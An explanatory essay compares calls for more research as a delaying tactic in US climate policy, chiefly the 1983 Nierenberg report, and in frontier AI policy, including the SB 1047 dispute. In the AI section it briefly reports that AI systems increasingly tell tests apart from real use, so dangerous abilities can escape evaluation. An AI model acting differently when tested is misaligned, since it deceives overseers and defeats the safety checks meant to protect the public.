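# Calls for more research as a delaying move in climate and AI policy

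## What a call for more research can ask for

A call for more research is advice to a government to study a danger further and to delay a binding measure because more study is needed. In the United States, scientists and officials gave this advice about carbon dioxide from the late 1970s into the 2000s. Since 2024, legislators, investors and academics have given it about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The two cases are compared here mainly because the climate case has had more than forty years to develop, while the AI case is still open.

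A call for more research is hard to argue with, because almost any danger that scientists understand poorly does need more research. But the call leaves open most of what a government has to decide, including whether to do anything else in the meantime and when the research is complete, so people who want opposite policies can both sign it.

### Instead of action, before it, or alongside it

A call for research instead of action asks for study in place of other measures. As policy it might read: "The department will monitor the problem and report on it every year, and will do nothing else." According to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of federal climate research, the administration of George H. W. Bush came close to this after 1989. Its only climate measures were mild improvements in the organisation and funding of climate science, until it added a few inexpensive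 energy efficiency policies in 1992.

A call for research before action makes study a condition of acting, as in "The agency will propose limits once it has established how much harm the product does." *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an example from December 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. If the condition doesn't name a finding or a date that would end the wait, research can replace action without anyone having decided that it should.

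Research alongside action means studying and acting at the same time: "From January, developers must register their largest systems and report serious accidents, and the agency will use what it learns to decide on limits." Casper and colleagues defend this approach by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin science can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, argument for postponing substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since registers and incident reports produce the missing information. They call such rules evidence-seeking policies. The same person can therefore support a light measure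 while research continues and still want more research before a heavy one.

The wording of a call often fits more than one of these readings. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, is a leading statement of evidence-based AI policy, the position that binding or costly AI rules should wait for strong evidence of the risk they address. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy, which is research before action. They also ask for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, which looks like research alongside action, but as Casper and colleagues point out, they give regulators no particular role in any of these. A minister could therefore cite the article to support a reporting law or to argue against passing any law.

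### What goes on in the meantime

The activity under study continues while researchers work. According to the American Institute of Physics history, if federal science and policy never come together and nothing happens in the end, "inaction would itself be a policy". Any harm from a call for more research therefore depends on what happens by default and how fast.

In climate policy, emissions continue by default while research is under way. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency, projects that fossil fuels and land use will together emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. It estimates that the world can emit only 150 billion tonnes more for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. At the 2026 rate, more than 210 billion tonnes would be emitted during a five-year study begun today.

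Those tonnes matter because the gas accumulates. CSIRO reports that land and oceans have taken up 49% of human emissions over the past decade. The rest stays in the air, where the concentration is now 54% above its pre-industrial level. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, cutting emissions only slows the rise until net emissions approach zero, when the concentration starts to fall. Part of the gas remains for centuries to millennia. An earlier IPCC assessment estimated that 15 to 40% of a very large pulse of emissions would still be in the air after 1,000 years. *Carbon Dioxide's Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (Shindell, 2023) reports that the temperature at which warming levels off depends largely on total emissions up to that point, so a tonne emitted during the study adds about as much to warming as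 one emitted afterwards.

Warming also lags behind the buildup of carbon dioxide because the oceans absorb heat. In 1979 the US National Research Council compared the ocean to a flywheel that would slow observable climate change, and warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Anyone who waits for unmistakable warming before acting keeps adding carbon dioxide in the meantime.

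By default, AI companies keep training and releasing systems. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code, whereas older software did one. Developers train a system by feeding large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units, instead of writing rules for it to follow. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

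Nobody specified in advance what such an AI system can do, so its developers have to find out by testing it. In a capability evaluation, testers set the system tasks that a dangerous use would involve and score the results. They may ask it to find security holes in software or answer expert questions about handling pathogens. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Systems also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models anyway, but added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger.

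AI development continues quickly while policymakers wait for research. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A twelve-month study begun at the start of 2025 would have described systems that developers had already surpassed. Some releases are also permanent, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the connection strengths produced by training) once a developer has published them.

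Existing laws still apply in both fields during a delay, however. Casado proposed keeping current regulation in force, and fraud remains a crime when a criminal commits it with a chatbot. A delay also prolongs the benefits of the status quo along with the danger. Coal kept homes warm through the 1980s, and doctors, teachers and scientists already use general-purpose AI.

### Two errors, and who has to prove what

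A government facing an uncertain danger can err by acting when the danger proves small or by failing to act when it proves large. Bengio and colleagues call this problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Neither acting needlessly nor waiting too long is always the worse error. The harm of acting needlessly depends on the measure as much as on the danger. In the early climate debate, acting on a false alarm looked ruinous. The Environmental Protection Agency, which published the more pessimistic of two reports in autumn 1983, thought that only an outright ban on coal would delay the warming. William Elliott, an atmospheric scientist who helped run the Department of Energy's carbon dioxide research, had written privately in the late 1970s that without substitute fuels,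 drastic measures could disrupt the economy as badly as the climate change they were meant to prevent. By contrast, Casper and colleagues argue that if AI systems have to be registered and the danger turns out to be small, some companies will have done unnecessary paperwork. They concede that this estimate may be too optimistic, since rules that begin as paperwork can grow. Even so, a coal ban plainly needs stronger evidence than a register does.

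When evidence is thin, the burden of proof determines which mistake a society is more likely to make. If supporters of a limit must prove harm, the activity continues while there is doubt, and society is more likely to miss a real danger. Most countries instead require manufacturers of new medicines to prove safety, which keeps a product off the market while there is doubt and makes society more likely to lose something useful and harmless. In 2024, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and other California representatives put the burden on supporters when they opposed SB 1047, a state bill on advanced AI models, because they said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from such models. Even if they were right about the evidence, that would not justify rejecting the bill without a reason why its supporters should lose when evidence is scarce.

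The evidence bar is how strong the evidence must be before a measure counts as justified. Raising it means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and lowering it does the opposite. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which is the legitimate case for research. Whether research produces better evidence depends partly on who holds the information. Universities and public agencies could measure carbon dioxide for themselves, but AI developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, as Bengio and colleagues note. A rule that requires outsiders to prove harm therefore puts the burden of proof on the people with the least access to that information.

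### Motive and effect

The climate record suggests that asking who benefits from a call for research is an unreliable way to judge it. In 1980 the geochemist Wallace Broecker wrote to Senator Paul Tsongas that questions about carbon dioxide "should not become an immediate ingredient in energy policy decisions". In the letter, which features in the American Institute of Physics exhibit *Climate Change in the 1970s*, he predicted that a large increase in the gas would change the environment everywhere on the planet. He sincerely wanted the greatest possible research effort before action, because he thought that only firmer knowledge could justify a law limiting the use of coal. The following year, with no such law in place, the Reagan administration cut off most of the money for the Department of Energy's three-year-old research programme. According to the exhibit, officials were comfortable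 doing so because of the evident uncertainty of the science, which Broecker had offered as the reason to study harder.

People with opposite motives can also make the same call for research. In 1988, opponents of climate regulation inside the US government welcomed a long international scientific process because it would put off demands for action. According to the American Institute of Physics history, officials who worried about warming welcomed it too, because they expected thorough studies to create irresistible political pressure. The result was the IPCC, and both groups were partly right. The IPCC called for action with growing conviction in its reports, but Congress passed no substantial bill to cut emissions until 2022.

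Self-interest doesn't make a call for more research wrong, either. A White House memorandum accidentally made public around 1989 proposed "to raise the many uncertainties" as the best answer to public concern. The purpose was delay, but the uncertainties were real. Scientists had a stake as well. One cynical observer remarked at the time that emphasizing doubt justified larger research budgets while postponing decisions. Similar interests exist in the AI debate. Casper and colleagues report that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not list the industry affiliations of five of its authors. Those affiliations are a good reason to check the article's argument closely, but they don't refute it, and Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one camp. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US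 federal agencies, examines citations, which are easier to count than motives. It found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more citations of research and law than other commenters did, though a comment with many citations can still make a bad recommendation.

A reader can judge the likely effect of a call for more research on the day it appears, from what it leaves unregulated, for how long, and what would end the wait. The motives behind it usually become known only later, through leaked memos and archived letters.

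### Dates

- **1979:** JASON, a group of scientists who mostly advise the US military, and a National Research Council panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney each report on carbon dioxide and climate.
- **1983:** A National Academy of Sciences committee under William Nierenberg publishes *Changing Climate*, the Nierenberg report.
- **1990:** Congress passes the Global Change Research Act. The IPCC issues its first report.
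- **2001–02:** President George W. Bush announces a climate research initiative in June 2001, and his administration sets up the Climate Change Science Program the next year.
- **2023:** Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November.
- **2024:** A second summit meets in Seoul in May. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047. Bommasani and his co-authors, and later Casado, publish their calls for evidence-based AI policy.
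- **2025:** The first *International AI Safety Report* appears in January, and a summit follows in Paris in February.
- **2026:** Bengio and colleagues publish the second report in February, the month of the India AI Impact Summit.

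## Reading a recommendation to wait: the 1983 Nierenberg report

Official reports on a danger usually mix findings about the world, such as how much the planet will warm by a certain date, with advice about what a government should do. Advice never follows from findings alone, because it also depends on what the available measures would cost, how quickly researchers will learn more, and how much risk a country ought to accept. The Nierenberg report is useful for learning to separate the two, because several groups of experts examined carbon dioxide between 1977 and 1983, and groups with very different forecasts gave nearly the same advice.

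The committee's papers are in the archive of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) used them in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* to defend the committee against a critical 2008 paper. The first author, Nicolas Nierenberg, shares a surname with the committee's chairman, William Nierenberg, and gave the Nierenberg Foundation as his affiliation. That suggests a family interest in the chairman's reputation, but he and his co-authors quote the documents at length and give their place in the archive, which makes their use of the evidence easier to check.

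### What panels advised in 1979 and 1980

In 1979 the JASON group estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 2 to 3°C on average and the poles by 10°C. Its members, including William Nierenberg, nevertheless wrote that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions", because the costs and benefits of warming depended on its timing and size, which nobody could yet predict well. Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who led the study, went further when speaking for himself. He argued in the *Washington Post* against subsidies for synthetic fuels (liquid fuel or gas made from coal, oil shale or tar sands) and, according to the American Institute of Physics history, publicly called for taxes on carbon emissions. His position on subsidies, at least, was consistent with the group's advice against far-reaching action, since a government needs less evidence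 to refuse money to a dirtier fuel than to restrict the fuels people already burn.

The White House science office wanted an independent check on such estimates and on how certain they were, which led to the National Research Council's *Carbon dioxide and climate*, usually called the Charney report. Charney's panel put the most probable warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The panel searched for any overlooked effect that would reduce the warming to almost nothing and found none, and it left the social consequences to others.

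Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, wrote the report's warning that a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late. It appears in his introduction and is not one of the panel's findings. Nierenberg and colleagues correctly point out that he proposed no policy there, but the panel's finding that the oceans delay warming supports his concern. The panel wrote that people "may not be given a warning" until an appreciable change in climate is inevitable. This doesn't settle what a government should do, but it is a strong reason not to wait until the warming has been measured.

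In the spring of 1980 another academy panel, under the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling, considered the economic and social side of the carbon dioxide problem. Its members included William Nierenberg, the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the ecologist George Woodwell. The panel expected carbon dioxide to pose "exceedingly difficult and divisive policy questions", most of which it did not know enough to address. It then wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

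That sentence is a forecast about research, and the case for waiting depends on it. Three years earlier, the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977), written by scientists under Revelle, had been less hopeful. It said that reliable estimates of climate change "could very well require decades" and that converting the world to other energy sources would require "many decades". If each took forty years, for example, and the conversion had to wait for the research, a country that started the research in 1980 would finish converting in 2060. Schelling's panel could still have been right, because a government may learn enough to decide long before scientists can forecast the climate reliably. But the panel compared how fast people would learn only with how fast the problem would develop, and left out the time it takes to respond.

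### A study and a subsidy in one law

President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion plan for synthetic fuels in July 1979, after revolution in Iran had shut down the country's oil exports. In June 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to encourage production of 2 million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. These fuels release more carbon dioxide than the fuels they replace. To satisfy Senator Abraham Ribicoff and others who worried about this, Congress also used the act to order a comprehensive study from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy had three years to examine how burning fossil and synthetic fuels would affect carbon dioxide in the air, and what the economic, physical, climatic and social effects would be.

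Congress thus paid for research alongside action, but the action, subsidizing synthetic fuels, would add to the danger. In August 1979 MacDonald had written to the academy's president that he hoped the nation would try to understand the long-term consequences before it committed very large sums to these fuels, but Congress did not make the subsidies wait for the study.

Carter's officials demanded stronger evidence for warnings about carbon dioxide than for decisions about fuel. In April 1980 the president's science adviser, Frank Press, objected to another White House office's draft because it stressed the dangers of carbon dioxide. He called it a disservice to raise widespread concern about hazards that were still "so speculative and uncertain". According to the American Institute of Physics, officials avoided serious action on climate and trusted that experts would eventually tell the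 government unequivocally what to do. Even if experts narrowed the range of likely warming, they could not by themselves determine how much risk the government should accept in exchange for cheaper fuel.

### What the committee found

The academy gave the study to a Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed Scripps. The committee finished in October 1983, and its work appeared as the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), a volume of nearly 500 pages. Specialists wrote the chapters separately, and the members did not vouch for the details of each other's work, but they jointly endorsed a synthesis of about ninety pages at the front.

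William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, and Gary Yohe projected emissions. Earlier forecasters had usually assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing at a constant rate, commonly 4.3% a year, which would double carbon dioxide by 2035. Nordhaus proposed giving a low, a medium and a high value to each of many uncertain quantities, including population, economic growth and how easily users could switch to carbon-free fuels. He and Yohe then ran the model with different combinations of these values to estimate the probability of each level of emissions. In their average case, carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million, a nominal doubling, around 2070.

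A chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate* warned against basing policy on the average case alone: "to limit analysis to the best-guess path is to limit one's options". It recommended showing policymakers a full range of outcomes with the likelihood of each, so that they would still consider an early doubling of carbon dioxide, even if it was unlikely. A summary that gives only the year 2070 leaves out that range.

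On climate sensitivity, the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky reprinted the conclusions of the Charney report and of a 1982 review he had led. In that review, he and his colleagues had found no reason to revise Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The committee went further and judged that warming in the lower part of the range was more probable. A group led by Gunter Weller had reached this view from the temperature record, and its argument depended on how much carbon dioxide the air had held before industrialization.

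Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the calculation depends on how much of a doubling had already happened. The air held about 340 parts per million in the early 1980s. A rise from 300 to that level is about 18% of a doubling, and a rise from 265 is about 36%. The measured warming was the same in either case, so the lower starting level implies about half the sensitivity. Weller's group concluded that sensitivity could be as high as 4.5°C if the air had started near 300 parts per million, but had to be below about 3°C if it had started well below that. Leonard Machta, a member of the committee, thought the starting level might have been as low as 265.

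The argument also assumed that nothing else had interfered with the warming. Airborne particles from industry might have done so. Smagorinsky's panel had seen no significant long-term increase in them in remote regions outside the Arctic, but it could not say whether future changes in these particles would heat or cool the world. The lower estimate was therefore a reasonable reading of a short record, but the evidence for it was weaker than the words "more probable" suggest. The IPCC's 2007 assessment put the most likely sensitivity at 3°C.

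Revelle projected that the sea would rise about 70 cm over the next hundred years, well below the 144 to 217 cm of earlier studies. He thought a much faster rise was "not unlikely" in the centuries after that, because of events in Antarctica. In the synthesis, the committee called the 70 cm figure "modest-sounding on a calm day at the seashore" but listed erosion, storm surges and salt in groundwater among the problems such a rise could cause.

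The other chapters were mostly reassuring. Paul Waggoner expected no harm to American farming in the foreseeable future, apart from a possible shortage of water for irrigation, but his projection covered only one country and about thirty years. Weller's group did not believe that the temperature record yet confirmed any warming from carbon dioxide. But Smagorinsky's panel had estimated that the air and the top 500 metres of ocean take 20 to 30 years to respond, so a weak signal in 1983 gave little assurance that later warming would be small.

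Woodwell believed cleared forests were releasing 1.8 to 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while Machta and others thought the world's plants and soils might be absorbing carbon on balance. But William Nierenberg suggested, and Woodwell agreed, that reforestation would make an enormous difference whichever of them was right.

### What the committee advised

The committee recommended research before action on fossil fuels. It called for a vigorous, expanded research programme that included alternative fuels, and for no near-term change in energy policy. It also suggested that other greenhouse gases might be a more practical place to start than carbon dioxide.

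The Nierenberg report expressed more worry than its advice to wait suggests. In the executive summary, Nierenberg's committee wrote that it was "deeply concerned" about changes of this size and warned, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." In the preface, William Nierenberg called for "concern, but not panic" and wrote that some problems with no agreed solution, including carbon dioxide, are too important to avoid or ignore "until the fog lifts". The report can sound like an alarm or a dismissal, depending on whether someone quotes only the concern or only the advice.

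Nierenberg and colleagues argue that the advice fitted the findings, since nearly every chapter moved the critical decisions further into the future. But according to the minutes, the members had already agreed at a meeting in March 1982 that "talk about mitigation is premature". Nordhaus was only then proposing his new way of projecting emissions, and the authors did not finish drafting their chapters until the spring of 1983. The projected doubling in 2070 therefore can't have been the original reason for the advice. Most of the members had served together on Schelling's panel and seem to have brought its advice with them, and the later findings made that advice easier to defend.

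Experts often hold a view before they begin a study and keep it if the evidence allows, so this is not improper. But it helps a reader see which claims to examine. Showing that carbon dioxide would double in 2050 instead of 2070 would have weakened the case for waiting without refuting the belief behind it, that there was time to learn and that nothing useful could be done yet.

### A worse forecast with the same advice

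Two days before the committee's report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Steven Seidel and Dale Keyes, which predicted a faster and larger change than the committee did.

| | Nierenberg committee | Seidel and Keyes, EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | Around 2070, in the average case | By 2060 |
| Warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C per doubling, lower part more probable | 2°C by about 2040, more than 5°C by 2100 |
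| Sea-level rise | About 70 cm in a century | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| Advice | More research, including on alternative fuels; no near-term change in energy policy | More research on adapting to warming and on climate sensitivity |

The dates for a doubling are only ten years apart. Seidel and Keyes also assumed a somewhat higher climate sensitivity, which widened the gap in temperature. Smagorinsky criticized the result, telling an audience at Youngstown University that the agency had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers".

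The advice in the two reports was nevertheless much the same. Seidel and Keyes considered a coal ban the only effective measure. It would have started in 2000 and also covered shale oil, but they judged it economically and politically impossible. Even the ban would have lowered the expected warming only from 5°C to 3.5°C. They expected no reasonable measure to make a significant difference, so they recommended that the country prepare to adapt.

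People who expected 5°C of warming and people who expected much less both recommended research, so the size of the warming did not decide the question. Both groups based their advice on the belief that no acceptable substitute for fossil fuels was ready. A country in that position can study the climate indefinitely without getting closer to acting, because better forecasts don't produce a cheaper fuel. Research on alternatives might, and in that respect the committee's advice was better aimed than the EPA's.

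Both reports are more open to criticism for what they counted as a useful measure. Seidel and Keyes asked what would substantially delay the warming, a demanding test for one country's first step. Nordhaus was already using his model to estimate how high carbon taxes would have to be before large numbers of users switched fuels. A smaller tax would have had little effect on the temperature in 2040, but it would have given companies a reason to develop the alternatives everyone was waiting for.

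The Reagan administration reacted badly to the EPA report and cited *Changing Climate* as proof that the agency had exaggerated. The forecasts did disagree, and the administration used that disagreement to dismiss a report that had not asked for a coal ban. Nierenberg and colleagues note that the committee's projections turned out much closer to the 2007 scientific consensus than the EPA's. On that evidence, the White House preferred the better forecast, but that doesn't settle whether waiting was the right response to it.

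### The research budget

A government that waits in order to learn has to fund the research. In 1977 the Department of Energy was spending $1.5 million a year on carbon dioxide research, and its officials asked for as much as $30 million. The department won large increases over the next few years, although the American Institute of Physics notes that some of the increase was money transferred from other programmes. Funding stopped growing in 1980, before Reagan took office, as Congress tried to balance the budget.

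The Reagan administration then planned to cut research on carbon dioxide in particular, which it considered unnecessary. After the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on evidence of warming from the NASA scientist James Hansen, the Department of Energy withdrew funding it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people. Representative Albert Gore and a few others in Congress held hearings on the proposed cuts, and the press coverage embarrassed the administration enough to prevent the worst cuts. Several important programmes still ended abruptly. In 1982 a subcommittee of the House Science and Technology Committee took part in another hearing, where Energy Department officials had to explain the president's 1983 budget request and the changes in the programme's scope and direction.

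The institute's two accounts differ on how severe the cuts were. In its exhibit on the 1970s, it says the administration cut off most of the money for the department's programme. In its history of federal research, it says scientists and their allies narrowly prevented "a total gutting" of work on the greenhouse effect. Both can be true if the department's programme was cut more deeply than the field as a whole, which also had funding from NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

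The White House science office provided $250,000 for the Nierenberg study in 1980, but the Carter administration left without authorising the rest, and most of the work stopped for most of a year. Reagan's science office approved the remaining funds in June 1981, with support from Congress and the Department of Energy, and the National Research Council carried out the study under a contract with that department. The Reagan administration was paying for an assessment of the problem at about the time it was trying to cut the research that future assessments would depend on.

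These cuts came before the report, so the committee's advice did not cause them, but they do affect how one should read it. In 1983 an administration that had called carbon dioxide research unnecessary was relying on a committee that wanted much more of it. The White House could follow the recommendation to leave energy policy alone by doing nothing, but expanding research as the committee recommended required money every year.

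### The dispute over the chairman

Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell criticised the committee in a 2008 paper, *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*. They argued that by 1980 scientists were moving towards agreement on the need to limit carbon dioxide. They said that the chairman, William Nierenberg, believed people would easily adapt to a new climate, and that in the synthesis he played down the physical scientists' concerns and gave more weight to the economists. In their view, this recast an emerging consensus on prevention as a problem of adaptation. They also suggested that politics influenced him. Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues reply that the synthesis was the committee's joint view and typical of its time.

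Archival documents settle several of the smaller points in Nierenberg's favour. Suomi asked him to lead the academy's work on carbon dioxide in the autumn of 1979, a year before the election, so his place on Reagan's transition team cannot explain the choice. Ribicoff had asked for a study of economic and social effects, which is reason enough to have economists on the committee. The lower estimate of climate sensitivity came from Weller's group, and Nierenberg did not add it without evidence. A 1978 remark in which he seems to dismiss carbon dioxide comes from a memo about how hard it is to forecast climate. According to John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, a staff member named Jesse Ausubel wrote most of the synthesis, with some guidance and editing from Nierenberg.

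More than twenty people commented on the draft, and most liked the synthesis. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had built his career on nuclear power, complained that the report gave an impression of "let's cool it" and wanted a prominent statement in favour of reactors. Another reviewer made the opposite complaint, that the authors had missed a chance to calm "generally extreme visions" of the danger. Oreskes and her co-authors cite only Weinberg. With one dissenter on each side, the reviews give little support to the idea that the chairman's peers found his text plainly slanted.

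The other evidence in the chairman's defence is weaker. Perry told Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection, but he was recalling events from 24 years earlier and had helped to run the committee. He did, however, write to the chairman in November 1983 that "everyone likes the report". Nierenberg and colleagues also point out that the first thirteen of the executive summary's 21 paragraphs are purely scientific, but that doesn't show which paragraphs readers were meant to act on. They could not find the exact draft sent to the reviewers or the committee's reply to the reviews, so the archive doesn't show how the text changed in its last months. Minutes also seldom record members' private opinions of a document they had signed.

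The dispute is partly about what scientists agreed on. Nierenberg and colleagues accept that by 1980 most scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet significantly, but deny that they agreed on how serious this would be or what to do. The record mostly supports them. The JASON group and Schelling's panel both advised against early action, and an international meeting at Villach, Austria, said it was premature to plan to control carbon dioxide levels. Nierenberg and colleagues also quote the historian Spencer Weart, who wrote that nobody of consequence proposed to regulate emissions. This is slightly overstated, since MacDonald wanted a carbon tax. According to the American Institute of Physics, he and other leading experts had told a White House council to expect "an extremely serious international disruption within the lifetimes of those now living". Oreskes and her co-authors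 can therefore name prominent scientists who thought the danger was close, but they have not shown a consensus for action that the chairman could have suppressed.

The committee's advice can be judged without knowing William Nierenberg's motives in 1983, although he later worked against climate measures. Whether he shaped the synthesis in bad faith or every member sincerely agreed with every line, Weller's estimate followed from its assumptions, and the EPA found no acceptable way to prevent the warming. Either way, the committee also called mitigation premature before it had its main findings, and Schelling's comparison left out the time needed to replace fossil fuels. Nierenberg and colleagues defend the recommendations in detail but mention no finding or date that would have obliged the government to look at fuel policy again. A reader could have asked for one in October 1983 without seeing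 the committee's minutes.

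## How much evidence is demanded: the dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The Nierenberg committee never stated what evidence would have changed its advice. Few people who call for more research do, so a reader usually has to look at how they treat existing evidence to infer how much they would require.

Someone who says there is too little evidence for a rule may mean that nobody has shown one of four things: that the harm has happened, that the product could cause it, that the product makes it more likely than it already was, or that the rule would help. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Court records and hospital data can show that a harm has happened. To find out whether it could happen, researchers might ask one group of beginners to plan a harmless laboratory procedure with an AI system and another group to do it with only a search engine, then compare the results.

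It also matters whether anyone could get the required evidence in time. A regulator who waits until a medicine makes a few patients ill can still protect everyone else. With a weapon that would kill thousands of people at once, the first case is the disaster the rule is supposed to prevent. If policymakers accept only past cases as proof of such a danger, no one can provide that proof in time, however reasonable the demand sounds.

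### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of California's SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the full bill the following February. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and expensively modified versions of them, according to Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found. They would not have needed a licence or advance permission.

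Developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and they would have needed a way to shut such a model down.

Experts and politicians who usually agree disagreed about California's AI bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

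Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024. She alone signed the letter, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published it. She supported rules against "demonstrable risks" and saw ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, but "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration".

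Her sentence about mass casualties is ambiguous. She may have wanted evidence that an AI model had already contributed to a massacre, which could exist only after one had happened, or evidence that a model could contribute to one, which laboratories could have supplied. The contrast she drew with harms "already a problem in our communities" suggests the first meaning, but she never said which she intended.

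Lofgren also objected that the science of testing was immature. The bill's liability rules relied on standards and evaluations that did not yet exist, so developers could not be confident they had complied. Agencies and companies could answer this objection by writing better tests. Lofgren would have made a stronger case by naming the tests she was waiting for.

In his reply, Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Wiener added that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He and Lofgren disagreed more about which facts should count than about the facts themselves. His evidence was about what models might soon be able to do and did not show harm that had already happened.

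Wiener cited draft testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards. He conceded that the guidance wasn't final, but argued that a legislature that insisted on completely clear standards would "never enact any legislation at all". That prediction is too strong, since standards do get written. But a duty to test would have given companies a reason to help write them, and the bill's opponents didn't address that.

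After the legislature substantially amended the bill in mid-August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that there was still no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time". They did welcome a new public reporting duty and protection for whistleblowers. In effect, they demanded less evidence for the parts of the bill that would produce information than for the parts that would restrict developers. More evidence about AI would not have changed their other objections. They wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead of the states, and they thought that controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons would work better than controlling models.

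An industry coalition demanded much stronger evidence. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because there were no real-world examples of the misuse the bill addressed. Since the bill defined critical harm to include weapons that cause mass casualties, the coalition was asking for evidence that could exist only after mass casualties had occurred.

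Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September but rejected the coalition's reasoning. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He also accepted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). However, he wanted any rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

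Newsom mainly objected to which models the bill covered. He said it put strict requirements on even the most basic uses of a large model and none on smaller, specialised models, which might turn out to be just as dangerous. In a statement from the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. But the two criticisms are compatible if size is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues accept that it can be, but answer that size may be the only workable guide until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

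Researchers could do the analysis Newsom asked for without waiting for a disaster, by measuring successive models of different sizes. But he didn't say what result would justify a law, which left the decision with him. California adopted a narrower law on advanced AI the following year.

### The case for a high bar

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published five days before the veto of SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) cited the dispute over the bill as a sign that researchers disagreed about what evidence policymakers should use. They wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy, arguing that significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good.

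For example, a US executive order and the European Union's AI Act both single out models by how much computation went into training them, but Bommasani and colleagues see no solid evidence for the thresholds chosen. A badly placed threshold burdens harmless developers and misses dangerous ones, while the public assumes that someone has dealt with the problem.

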